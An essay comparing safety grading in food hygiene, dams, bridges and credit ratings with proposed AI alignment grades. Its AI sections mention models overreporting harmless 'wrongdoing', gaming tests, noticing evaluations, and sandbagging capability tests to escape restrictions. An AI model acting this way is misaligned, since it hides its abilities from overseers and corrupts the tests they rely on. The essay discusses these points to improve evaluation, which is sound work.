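# Single-Number Safety Ratings in Other Fields as Precedents for Grading AI Alignment

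## What a single-number safety grade is

A single-number safety grade, or scalar grade, is one number, letter, star count or colour that represents the overall safety of a thing. Investors use letter grades for the chance that a borrower will fail to repay, and car buyers use star ratings for protection in a crash. In the last few years, researchers, companies and campaign groups have begun to grade artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Other fields have used such grades for decades, one for more than a century, and their record is the closest thing to evidence on how well a grade for AI would work.

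### The steps behind a grade

Cafés in England, Wales and Northern Ireland often have a green and black window sticker showing a hygiene rating from 0 ("urgent improvement necessary") to 5 ("very good"). The Food Standards Agency, the food regulator for those three countries, runs the scheme with local councils. Its guidance to councils describes all seven steps for turning the state of a kitchen into a rating, and any scalar grade involves the same steps.

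1. Choose the object and the harm. The object here is a food business that sells directly to the public, and the harm is illness from badly handled food. Manufacturers and most wholesalers fall outside the scheme. A supermarket with its own bakery, if it has registered as one business, gets one rating for the whole.
2. Measure. A council officer visits the premises. The agency does not allow a rating that rests only on paperwork or on the owner's own account.
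3. Convert the measurements into scores. The officer scores food handling, the state of the building, and confidence in the management. Low scores are good: 0 is a high standard, and 25 (30 for management) is the worst. A fridge that mostly stays below 8°C but warms up when the kitchen is busy is the kind of lapse that earns a 10.
4. Combine the scores. The officer adds the three.
5. Cut the result into bands. A total of 15 or less can earn a 5, a total of 20 a 4, and so on down to 0 for anything over 50.
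6. Publish. The ratings appear online. Businesses in Wales and Northern Ireland must also display the sticker, according to the Food Standards Agency, while those in England may choose. Food Safety News, in *Upward trend of hygiene rating display continues in England* (2025), reported that 72% of English businesses displayed it in late 2024, which was fewer than claimed to.
7. Attach consequences. Businesses with good scores see inspectors less often. Very bad scores bring quick return visits and possibly closure, and customers can eat elsewhere.

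Each of these steps requires a judgement. To score confidence in management, for instance, the officer has to predict whether the business will follow the rules after the visit. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission's research centre wrote in 2008, says that building such a number owes more to craftsmanship than to any accepted scientific rule. The labels also need careful reading, because a business can earn a 5 in the hygiene scheme, described as "very good", through basic compliance with the law.

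### Ordinal and calibrated scales

An ordinal scale ranks items by safety without showing how much safer one is than another. A calibrated scale assigns each grade a probability of failure, which can be checked against observed failures.

The hygiene scale is ordinal, since the agency attaches no probability of food poisoning to a 5 or a 2, but the agency has checked that the order is roughly right. The Food Standards Agency's *Evidence of relationship between food business hygiene compliance and measures of food safety* matched two sets of laboratory results from food samples (37,304 and 7,115 of them) and 150 outbreaks of illness to the ratings that the businesses held beforehand. Businesses rated 3 or higher had a smaller share of unsatisfactory samples and were less likely to have an outbreak. A later release, the agency's *FSA marks 15 years of food hygiene ratings* (2025), reports that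 businesses rated 2 or below are twice as likely to have links to an outbreak as higher-rated businesses.

Knowing the relative risk helps a diner choose between two cafés, but a hospital deciding whether a caterer rated 3 is safe enough for its patients needs to know the absolute risk. A caterer with twice the risk of another could still be very safe if the other's risk is tiny. To calibrate the scale, the agency would need the number of illnesses per business at each rating. It gives good reasons why that is hard to get, including that many people never report food poisoning and that investigators struggle to trace an illness to one kitchen.

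AILuminate, a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines a relative scale with a fixed one. It grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by the percentage of their responses that break a written standard. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines "Good" as between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference system built from two smaller models, so the grade's meaning shifts if MLCommons changes the reference. "Excellent" means fewer than 0.1% violating responses, a fixed rate that anyone with the test could check. Both grades measure how often a chatbot gives bad answers to test prompts, not how often it causes harm in use.

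### The averaging rule and the minimum rule

Step four, combining the scores, has two simple forms. Under the averaging rule, strength in one part offsets weakness in another. Under the minimum rule, the weakest part sets the whole grade. Take two invented cafés, marked out of 10, with high marks good this time:

| | Food handling | Building | Management | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
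| Café A | 9 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Café B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The averaging rule puts A first and the minimum rule puts B first, from the same six marks. Neither result is a mistake. The averaging rule lets spotless tiles make up for a manager who does not understand cross-contamination, while the minimum rule does not, and more inspection cannot settle which rule is right. Choosing the weights in an average raises the same difficulty. The European Commission handbook calls weights value judgements, and adds that equal weights are still weights and can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing others.

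AI researchers use averages too. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) computes overall alignment as the ordinary average of scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) uses the geometric mean of seven dimensions, multiplying the seven scores and taking the seventh root. A low score pulls a geometric mean down more than it does an ordinary average, but doesn't determine the result alone. Café A would get about 6.2 and still rank above B. If its management mark fell from 3 to 2, it would get about 5.5 and rank below B, though its ordinary average of 6.7 would still be higher than B's.

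The hygiene scheme also compromises between averaging and the minimum rule. Officers add the scores, which is equivalent to averaging, but each band also has a cap on the worst single score. In the official scoring, where low is good, a business with scores of 10, 10 and 10 gets a rating of 3, while one with 5, 5 and 20 gets a 1, although both total 30. The drawback of moving towards the minimum rule is that the grade comes to depend on one measurement, so an error in that measurement becomes an error in the grade.

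### What an alignment grade would measure

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and many now let it run code, send email and operate other software. Alignment is how well such a system's behavior matches what people intend and value. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) divides alignment into a normative problem, specifying the right values, and a technical problem, making the system act on them.

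An alignment grade is a single number that rates how reliably an AI model pursues what it should pursue and avoids what it should avoid. Alignment differs from ability. A model that cannot write a working program lacks ability, while one that could write it but instead alters the test so that a broken program passes is misaligned.

Testers mostly judge this from behaviour. The simplest tests put questions to a model and mark the answers, while more elaborate ones stage a situation. Petri, a free tool that the AI developer Anthropic released in October 2025, uses other models to stage situations. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, for example to test whether a model will resort to blackmail to preserve its goals. A second model, the auditor, builds a setting around the instruction, plays the user and fakes the output of any software that the tested model tries to use.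 A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other traits. In one set of trials, the tested models worked for fictional organisations whose files held evidence of supposed wrongdoing. Some of them tried to report it even when it was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Petri also produces an overall score for "misaligned behavior", which is in effect a single-number grade. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), each model went through 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, and three judges then scored all 362 transcripts. The result is still ordinal. Anthropic cautions that the scores are meaningful mainly relative to one another, because their absolute level depends on how many of the scenarios could tempt a model to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary. It also reports that many capable models can recognise a test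 and adjust their behaviour. Anthropic still makes comparative claims, and in July 2026 it called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date" on its automated audit.

The choice of what to grade matters as much for AI as it does for a supermarket with a bakery, because the same model can sit inside many products, each with its own instructions, software and users. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) audits existing benchmarks and argues that they largely miss alignment at the level where people use the system. A grader can also assess the company instead of the model, as the AI Safety Index does with letter grades. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes grading the documents in which AI companies explain how they will keep catastrophic risks acceptable, with marks from A to F on seven criteria. A company could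 earn an A for its document and still release a model that lies to its users, or publish no document and release a well-behaved model. The hygiene scheme combines both kinds of assessment, counting confidence in management in the same total as the state of the kitchen.

### Five fields that grade risk

Credit ratings are the oldest of the five. Private agencies, chiefly S&P, Moody's and Fitch, grade borrowers and the bonds they sell with letters from AAA down. Investors, banks and regulators use these grades to judge the risk that a borrower will not repay. The AAA ratings on mortgage securities that collapsed in 2008 are probably the best-known failure of any single-number grade.

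Organisations such as Euro NCAP and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash new cars under fixed conditions and award them up to five stars. Buyers use the stars to choose a car, and manufacturers advertise them.

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (a United Nations agency) and several other bodies publish the number of accidents per million flights. Regulators, airlines and insurers use this rate to see whether flying is getting safer.

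Serious accidents at nuclear power stations are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them, so engineers calculate it from a model of the plant. Regulators such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set numerical goals for the risk to the public and compare the calculated risk with those goals when deciding what a plant must change.

Engineers working for governments and owners inspect and grade dams and bridges. Public agencies use the grades to decide which structures to repair first, how often to inspect them and where to require an emergency plan.

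### The case for one number, and the case against

Most people who depend on a safety judgement cannot interpret the evidence for it. A single number lets them compare things they otherwise could not, and gives the owners of badly graded things a reason to improve them. The share of food businesses with the top hygiene rating has risen by more than 24% since 2013, and the Food Standards Agency credits its scheme with driving up standards. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* aims to encourage a similar "race to the top" among AI companies. However, higher hygiene ratings do not show that illness has fallen, and the agency's analysis of samples and outbreaks could not establish cause. Diners also put limited pressure on businesses to improve their ratings. Of those who expected to eat out in December 2025, 36% said they would consider the rating, while 71% said they would consider the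 quality of the food.

A better argument for the single number is that people have to make decisions. A council must close a kitchen or leave it open, and a developer must release a model or hold it back. Each decision reduces all the evidence to a yes or a no, so even without a grade, somebody has to weigh considerations such as a model's deceptiveness and its usefulness against each other. A published rule at least lets critics see the weights and challenge them.

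But a single grade discards information. More than 335,000 food businesses share the top hygiene rating, and one with three scores of 0 gets the same sticker as one with three scores of 5. In AI, a single grade can hide serious failures. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in ten domains. The best six all averaged above 83%, yet none of them behaved safely most of the time in tests of privacy and impersonation, while the model that came last overall scored 90.9% on misinformation. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects to averaging itself. A weighted sum lets a model trade safety and legality for helpfulness, so a high enough helpfulness score can offset a severe violation. The paper calls this the "scalar fallacy". This is a strong objection to averages, but it has little force against the minimum rule.

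A separate complaint is false precision. After statistical correction, the same 20-model comparison showed no model to be significantly better or worse than any other, although a league table would still rank them from first to twentieth. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review of the report Anthropic published with that model, finds some of the verdicts more confident than the methods warrant. One reason is that the judge models came mostly from the same family as the model being tested, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

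Publishing component grades alongside the overall grade largely addresses the complaint about lost information, and MLCommons already does this with a grade for each hazard. Component grades don't reduce false precision, since each rests on fewer tests than the overall grade and is therefore noisier. Wide bands do help with false precision because they hide differences too small to trust, but they also mean that a small change near a boundary can change the rating. For example, a café with three scores of 5 loses its top rating if one of them worsens to 10.

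## Deciding whether to grade the hazard or the condition (dams and bridges)

A café that serves 30 people a day and a hospital kitchen that feeds 2,000 get the same hygiene rating for the same standard of hygiene, although an outbreak at the hospital would be far worse. The rating describes the state of the kitchen and leaves out how much harm a lapse would do. Engineers grade dams on both, using separate scales. A hazard class grades how much harm would follow if the dam failed, regardless of its condition, and a condition rating grades the state the dam is in.

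### Two grades for one dam

US regulators sort dams into three hazard classes. Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential*, a page from the state's dam regulator, defines them this way:

| Class | Deaths if the dam fails | Economic and environmental losses |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None expected | Low, mostly on the owner's property |
| Significant | None expected | Yes |
| High | Probably one or more | Yes, but not necessary for this class |

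Engineers assign a dam's hazard class by assuming that the dam has failed, working out where the water would go and looking at who lives there. One probable death is enough for the top class, so a dam above a single farmhouse can be in the same class as a dam above a city.

The condition rating comes from inspection and engineering analysis. The US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams uses four ratings. "Satisfactory" means that engineers know of no deficiency and expect the dam to withstand floods and earthquakes as the rules require. A "fair" dam is sound in normal operation but might not withstand a rare flood or earthquake. A "poor" dam has a deficiency that matters in normal operation, and an "unsatisfactory" dam needs emergency repair.

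A new dam in perfect order is classed as "high hazard" if people live below it, and an old one can enter the class without any change to its structure when a developer builds houses in the valley. Regulators evidently expect people to misread the term as meaning that the dam is about to burst. Hawaii's page has "NOT" in capitals twice, once to deny that the class reflects the dam's condition and once to deny that it indicates the likelihood of failure. People can also wrongly assume that a "low hazard" dam is sound, when it may be close to collapse.

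The three classes were created to fix inconsistencies in earlier ratings. *Federal Guidelines for Dam Safety*, which set them out, describes numerous older systems that differed between and even within federal and state agencies. All of them tried to grade the consequences of failure, but they used different terms for similar ideas and left many terms undefined, so neither the agencies nor the public could compare results.

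### Merging the two

An owner with hundreds of dams and a limited budget needs both grades to decide which dam to repair first. The owner would start with a crumbling dam on a farm pond if they used only the condition rating, or with a sound dam above a city if they used only the hazard class. The Army Corps, which runs about 700 dams, therefore combines the likelihood and consequences of failure by giving each dam a Dam Safety Action Classification from 1 (very high urgency) to 5 (normal).

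A hypothetical dam has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year, and its failure would kill 10 people. A second has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and its failure would kill 1,000. Multiplying likelihood by deaths gives 0.01 expected deaths a year for each, so a scheme based on this product would put both in the same class. But the first dam needs repair, while the second is already very reliable, and a better warning system there might save more lives than strengthening the dam. Many people would also consider one disaster with 1,000 deaths worse than a hundred disasters with 10 deaths each, but the expected deaths are the same.

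The merged class is still the better tool for setting priorities. But a reader who sees only the class can't tell whether the dam is weak or many people live downstream, and so can't tell what to do. As with component grades, publishing the two inputs beside the class solves this.

### How the United States grades bridges

Bridge inspectors rate condition only. They give separate ratings, from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed), to the deck (the part that carries traffic), the superstructure (the beams or trusses that hold up the deck) and the substructure (the piers and foundations). An 8 means the inspector noted no problems, and a 7 means there are some minor ones. A 5 means the main structural parts are sound but may have minor cracking or loss of material, and a 4 means the deterioration is advanced.

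The overall grade follows the minimum rule. A bridge is "good" if the lowest of its three ratings is 7 or more, "fair" if it is 5 or 6, and "poor" if it is 4 or less. The rule suits bridges because an excellent deck can't make up for a failing pier.

The sufficiency rating, an older federal grade from 0 to 100, helped determine which bridges could receive federal money. Structural adequacy counted for up to 55 points, fitness for modern traffic (such as the width of the road) for up to 30, and how essential the bridge was to the public for up to 15, with some further deductions. A strong bridge could lose points for narrow lanes or for carrying heavy traffic with no short detour. The rating therefore made some sense as a guide to spending, but a score of 50 did not mean that a bridge was half as safe as it should be.

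### Three failures and what the grades had said

The Edenville Dam in Michigan collapsed on 19 May 2020 after heavy rain, and its water overwhelmed another dam downstream. About 10,000 people left their homes and nobody died. Edenville was in the high hazard class, and in 2018 the state had rated its condition unsatisfactory, the lowest rating. Both grades fit what happened, but the condition rating did not identify the weakness that destroyed the dam. The known defect was a spillway too small for an extreme flood, and federal regulators had revoked the owner's licence to generate power because of it. An independent forensic team concluded in 2022 that loose sand in the embankment had suddenly lost its strength as the lake rose, and that the slope slid away before water went over the top. A bigger spillway would have kept the lake lower, so the two defects are connected.

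The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people. Inspectors had rated its superstructure 4 since 1991, and its sufficiency rating was 50. The poor rating reflected corrosion, cracking and other wear, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to a design error from the 1960s. Some of the steel plates that joined the beams were about half as thick as they should have been, and they gave way under the combined weight of added road surface, traffic and construction materials. Inspectors look for deterioration from a bridge's original state, and these plates had been too thin since it opened. More than 70,000 other American bridges had the same "structurally deficient" label at the time and did not collapse.

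The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore had no such label. Inspectors found its deck, superstructure and substructure satisfactory in March 2021 and again in May 2023, and rated the protection around its piers as in place and functioning properly, according to the NTSB's *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025). On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power and struck Pier 17. Much of the bridge fell, killing six members of a road crew.

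The inspectors probably made no mistake, because their ratings described the bridge and the danger came from the ships. In 1980 a container ship about a tenth of the Dali's weight had hit the same pier. The pier's concrete and timber fender stopped the ship, and the owner rebuilt the fender to the original design. By 2023 ships were making 3,775 passages a year between the two main piers, and some of those ships were far too large for the fender to stop. An inspector could truthfully record that the protection was working as designed, even though the design had become inadequate.

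A method for grading the missing risk had existed since 1991, when the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which writes the standards for bridge design, published a way to calculate how often ships can be expected to make a bridge collapse. For each exposed pier, engineers multiply the number of ships that pass in a year by the probability that a ship goes off course, the probability that an off-course ship hits the pier, and the probability that the impact causes a collapse. They adjust the result for any protection the pier has, then add the results for all the piers. For a critical bridge, the total should be no more than 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, a year.

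NTSB did the calculation after the collapse and found that the Key Bridge's risk was almost 30 times the threshold (NTSB, 2025), or a little under 3 in 1,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of a ship bringing down a bridge within 50 years would be about 14%, compared with 0.5% for a bridge exactly at the threshold. Pier 17, which the Dali hit, was about 15 times over the threshold by itself, according to the Washington news station WTOP (2025), so it accounted for roughly half of the total risk.

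These numbers are model estimates, and one collapse can't confirm them. NTSB notes that a bridge below the threshold may still fall and one above it may never fall. But the result was so far over the limit that moderate errors in the inputs would not have changed the conclusion.

The owner, the Maryland Transportation Authority, had never done the calculation, and WTOP reports that the agency could not give NTSB data such as ship speeds, water depths and the strength of the piers. Skipping the calculation broke no rule. AASHTO recommended the assessment for bridges designed before 1991, but federal highway officials could not require it, because their authority over existing bridges covered only the traffic load that a bridge can carry. NTSB found 68 other bridges of similar age, also over waterways used by ocean-going ships, whose owners had not assessed the risk from recent ship traffic.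 It describes their level of risk as unknown, which is more accurate than inferring it from a satisfactory condition rating.

An alignment grade would have the same limit. It would cover the failures its tests look for, under the conditions testers use, so a good result for honesty in conversation might be little help in predicting how a model would behave just after receiving control of a company's servers. Naming the failures that a grade leaves out would have helped in Baltimore, and an AI grader could do it in one paragraph.

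### How far inspectors disagree

Even within its scope, a condition rating depends on the inspector who gives it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges* (2001) is the most thorough test of this. It had 49 working inspectors from 25 state agencies carry out ten tasks at seven test bridges. Six of the tasks were routine inspections that ended in ratings for the deck, superstructure and substructure. All the inspectors had the same instructions and tools. The researchers withheld earlier inspection reports so that nobody could copy the last rating, and they set their own reference ratings for comparison.

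On average, the group gave each component between four and five different ratings. The researchers predicted that 95% of ratings would fall within two points of the average, so one inspector could still find a component in good condition while another found it badly deteriorated. Only 42% of ratings matched the reference. Even under the most generous assumption, that the most common rating for each component is correct, the share rises only to 52%. However, 89% of ratings were within one point of the reference.

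These are the results for one of the bridges, whose reference ratings lie close to the line between poor and fair, with today's labels added:

| | Deck | Superstructure | Substructure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rating | 4 | 4 | 5 | Poor |
| Most common rating | 6 | 5 | 5 and 6 (tied) | Fair |
| Lowest and highest rating | 3 to 7 | 2 to 7 | 4 to 7 | |

Inspectors were lenient here, as they were overall, though only by about a quarter of a point on average. They were also less accurate on components in poor condition, where a correct rating is most useful. Some of the variation correlated with factors unrelated to the bridge, including the light and the inspector's eyesight and fear of traffic.

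The minimum rule can make such noise worse. Suppose all three components deserve a 5 and an inspector has an independent 25% chance of underrating each by one point. In 58% of inspections, at least one component then gets a 4 and a fair bridge is rated poor. In practice, one inspector's errors tend to be correlated, which lowers the figure, but it stays above 25% unless the errors always occur together.

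The experiment had its own distortions. Inspectors worked under time limits, had restricted access to some bridges, and lacked the previous report they would normally have. That report probably makes ratings more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate, because inspectors can repeat an earlier mistake. A developer could use the same design for an AI model by giving it to several independent teams, keeping each team from seeing the others' results, and publishing the spread along with the grade. Until then, a one-step difference between two models' grades may only reflect who tested them.

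### Hazard and condition in AI

AI developers already use something close to hazard classes, called capability thresholds. Each is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes such thresholds among the common elements of twelve companies' policies.

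OpenAI's scale for cyberattack ability has two levels, High and Critical. On 1 September 2026 the company designated GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2.

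None of these levels indicates whether a model is well behaved. Like "high hazard", "critical" is easy to misread as a description of condition, especially since it is the name of condition 2 on the bridge scale, two steps from collapse. OpenAI's designation means that a failure of control over Astra, or a theft of it, could do enormous damage. Astra could receive that designation whether it was perfectly aligned or badly misaligned.

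Alignment assessments, such as the automated audits that Anthropic runs with Petri, correspond to condition ratings. They don't measure hazard, so a better score doesn't mean a model is safer overall if its abilities have grown faster. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each lapse does ten times as much harm, the expected harm is five times as great.

The two scales also help explain a disagreement in US politics. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, the senator wants a permanent ban on AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions, while OpenAI has described raising limits on intelligence gradually as safety techniques improve. Sanders would cap the hazard regardless of condition, whereas OpenAI would allow more hazard as the condition improves. OpenAI's approach is roughly how dam regulators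 proceed, but it depends on being able to measure the condition.

Most other proposals concentrate on hazard. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in November 2026, would have the National Security Agency review new models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the Army Corps' merged class. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that the government could seek to block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. In that summary, the draft sets numerical thresholds for the consequence but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable" and "near-term", so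 officials and developers could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it met the test.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US policy proposal from November 2026, would create a common hazard scale for AI, modelled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Its levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels and the safeguards each requires, and would have six months to publish the levels. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether the safeguards matched the level.

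The proposal sensibly separates hazard from condition, and the history of dam classes supports a common scale. An OpenAI "High" and an Anthropic "CB-1" are no easier to compare than the old agencies' terms for dams. But only the hazard would get a published scale. Examiners would check the condition, and the proposal doesn't specify how they would express their findings, so the public might learn that a model was at the highest hazard level but not how well it was controlled.

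Six months also looks optimistic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading companies' own frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which examines a different plan for federal rules, warns that metrics for loss of control do not exist yet. That same month, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the small Commerce Department centre that tests AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

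### Where the analogy fails

Engineers can map the area a dam failure would flood without knowing whether the dam is cracked. That area depends on the volume of water and the shape of the valley, and defects in the concrete don't affect what they see downstream. Engineers can therefore grade the hazard separately from the dam's condition.

An AI model's hazard class can depend on its condition, because testers measure most dangerous abilities by asking the model to use them. For example, they might give it a copy of a protected computer system and see whether it can break in. A model that fails may lack the ability or may not be trying. A misaligned model that could tell it was being tested might hold back to avoid tighter restrictions, and its misalignment would then lower its hazard class. Errors would therefore be most likely among misaligned models with dangerous abilities, which most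 need correct classification.

The error can only understate the hazard, because a model can hide an ability but can't demonstrate one it doesn't have. A successful break-in is therefore good evidence of hazard whatever the model's alignment, and OpenAI's Critical designation is more reliable than a finding that some other model falls below a threshold. A low result needs extra support. Testers can train the model on examples of the task or look for signs that it recognised the test, though neither method is conclusive.

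The reliability of a condition grade also depends on the hazard. More capable models pose the greatest hazard and are generally better at noticing that they are being tested, so their alignment scores deserve less trust. This also undermines any merged grade that multiplies likelihood by consequence. A dam is no more likely to fail when the valley below is full of people, but a misaligned model might behave well until it had the access to do serious damage. A likelihood of failure estimated from harmless tests would then be far too low for the cases where failure would do serious damage.

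## Deciding what each step on the scale means (credit letters)

A bridge with a condition rating of 4 is in worse shape than one rated 5, but the federal scale doesn't assign either rating a yearly chance of collapse. Few people notice this omission because bridges so rarely collapse. But dozens of companies default on their debts every year, so anyone can compare credit ratings with what happened next, and economists and investors have long argued over what the letters mean.

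### What a letter claims

S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest, through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Investors call BBB− and above "investment grade" and everything lower "speculative grade". Moody's uses slightly different letters (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on down to C). Its *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023) describes each in words, such as "very low credit risk" for Aa, "low" for A, "moderate" for Baa and "high" for B. Both agencies split most letters into three, so an A1 from Moody's is a little safer than an A3.

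These definitions deliberately contain no numbers. Moody's calls its ratings "opinions of ordinal, horizon-free credit risk", meaning that they rank borrowers without promising a default rate over any period. Defaults jump in a recession and then fall back. If B meant a 3% chance of default in the next year, the agency would have to downgrade a great many borrowers as a recession approached and upgrade most of them soon afterwards. Moody's argues that this would disrupt investors without predicting medium- and long-term defaults much better. It therefore keeps ratings steady and lets the default rate for each letter vary.

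Moody's defines its letters in words, but the models it uses to rate some securities need numbers, so it converts the letters into default probabilities with a table from 1989. For the middle of the A, Baa, Ba and B categories, the table's ten-year default rates match what Moody's had observed since 1970. For Aaa and Aa2, Moody's set the rates lower than those it had observed. It filled in most of the rest by interpolation, and by 2023 it had not revised the table and had no plans to. Moody's describes the table as a fixed benchmark that keeps its models consistent, not as a forecast, and it adjusts other assumptions when risks change. But the table still gives a default probability for an A, which Moody's otherwise declines to do.

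Regulators make the same conversion when they use a letter to set how much capital a bank must hold. This rule only makes sense if the letter means roughly the same chance of loss for every borrower it covers.

Banks grade their own borrowers too, and they do state probabilities. To allow for the business cycle, they state an average over good and bad years. Global Credit Data's *Large Corporates PD and Default Rate Report 2025* (2025) compares these probabilities, from more than 50 banks, with the defaults of large companies between 2007 and 2024. In its headline figures, the stated and observed rates differ by a factor of about 1.6 for investment-grade borrowers and 2.6 for speculative ones. These errors are sizeable, but outsiders can see them only because the banks stated a number. The business cycle is therefore a good reason not to promise a default rate for next year, but a weaker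 reason not to promise any rate at all.

### How often each letter has failed

S&P Global publishes the share of companies at each letter on 1 January that defaulted by the end of the year. Its study of 1981 to 2024 has these figures, in percent:

| Rating | Average since 1981 | Lowest year | Highest year | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AA | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
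| A | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| BBB | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| BB | 0.56 | 0.00 | 4.24 | 0.17 |
| B | 2.93 | 0.25 | 13.84 | 1.72 |
| CCC/C | 26.12 | 0.00 | 49.46 | 28.36 |

The average default rate rises with each step down the scale, so the letters do rank companies by risk. KBRA, a smaller agency, reports broadly the same pattern for its own ratings from 2011 to 2025. But the steps are very unequal. Going from AA to A adds 0.03 percentage points to the yearly default rate, while going from B to CCC adds 23 points.

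Default rates follow the ratings less consistently in single years. In 1982, BB companies defaulted more often than B companies. The rate for B companies was 0.25% in 2007 and 10.87% in 2009, more than 40 times as high. B companies even defaulted less often in 2007 than BBB companies, rated two letters higher, did in 2002. Treating B as a fixed probability of default would therefore have been badly wrong in 2007, 2009 or both.

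Default rates also depend on what the rater counts as a default. S&P Global includes exchanges in which a distressed borrower gives investors materially less than it originally promised. These made up 59% of the 145 defaults in 2024, so excluding them would have cut the total by more than half.

### What the Gini ratio measures

S&P measures how well its ratings rank companies by default risk using the Gini ratio. It lists all the companies from the worst rating to the best and keeps a running count of the share of the year's defaulters at each point in the list. If the ratings were worthless, the first tenth of the list would contain about a tenth of the defaulters, whereas perfect ratings would put all the defaulters at the top. The Gini ratio measures where the actual ratings fall between these two cases, from 0% for worthless to 100% for perfect.

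In 2024 the ratio was 89.4%, largely because 97 of the 130 defaulters that had a rating at the start of the year were already in the CCC/C category. The average since 1981 is 82.9% over one year, falling to 71.7% over five years and 69.2% over seven, according to S&P Global. These are good results, but they concern order only. Suppose an invented agency sorts 3,000 companies into three bands and states a probability for each:

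| Band | Companies | Stated chance of default | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 0.5% | 5 | 50 |
| Bottom | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 200 |

The bands are in the right order, but every stated probability is a tenth of what it should be. A lender who had set aside money for 26 defaults would face 260. The Gini ratio here is 53%, short of 100% because some companies in the upper bands default and most in the bottom band survive. Multiplying all the probabilities by ten would correct them but leave the Gini ratio at 53%, because the calculation doesn't use the probabilities. S&P's 89.4% is therefore strong evidence that its letters rank companies well, but it doesn't support any probability that a bank or a regulator infers from them.

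### How many defaults would refute a grade

Checking a probability takes a different test. Suppose a rating band has a stated default rate of 0.2% a year and contains 1,000 companies, so two should default each year on average. If the stated rate is right, the chance of five or more defaults in a year is about 5%, and the chance of six or more is 1.6%, so six defaults would be good evidence that the rate is too low. A year with no defaults would prove little, since that happens 13.5% of the time even when the rate is right. Two such years in a row would happen less than 2% of the time, and would suggest that the rate is too high.

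This arithmetic assumes that companies default independently, but defaults cluster in recessions. BBB companies have averaged 0.14% a year, but in 2002 the rate was 0.99%, or about ten defaults per thousand. A band with a true long-run average of 0.2% could easily have a year like that. A fair test of the average would need decades of data, enough to cover several recessions.

Even decades of data are not enough to confirm the default rate for AAA. If AAA means a default rate of 0.01% a year and 100 companies hold the rating, one should default per century on average. From 1981 to 2024, S&P recorded no defaults within a year of holding a AAA rating, which is consistent with that rate but also with higher ones. If the true rate were 0.05%, the average for plain A, there would still be an 11% chance that none of the 100 companies defaulted in 44 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate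 is no higher than 0.01% would take about 300 years without a default.

The claim could be refuted much sooner if it were badly wrong. At a true default rate of 0.1%, ten times the claimed rate, the first default would come after about ten years on average. Default records can therefore show within a generation that a top grade is wildly optimistic, but they can't show whether it is good or merely decent.

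Following the same borrowers for longer helps, because most of those that default are downgraded first. Bond Case Briefs' *Muni Default History Poses a Ratings Riddle* (2015) reports S&P's finding that 0.87% of AAA corporate bonds defaulted within ten years, although no company has gone from AAA to default within one year.

### When the same letter means different things

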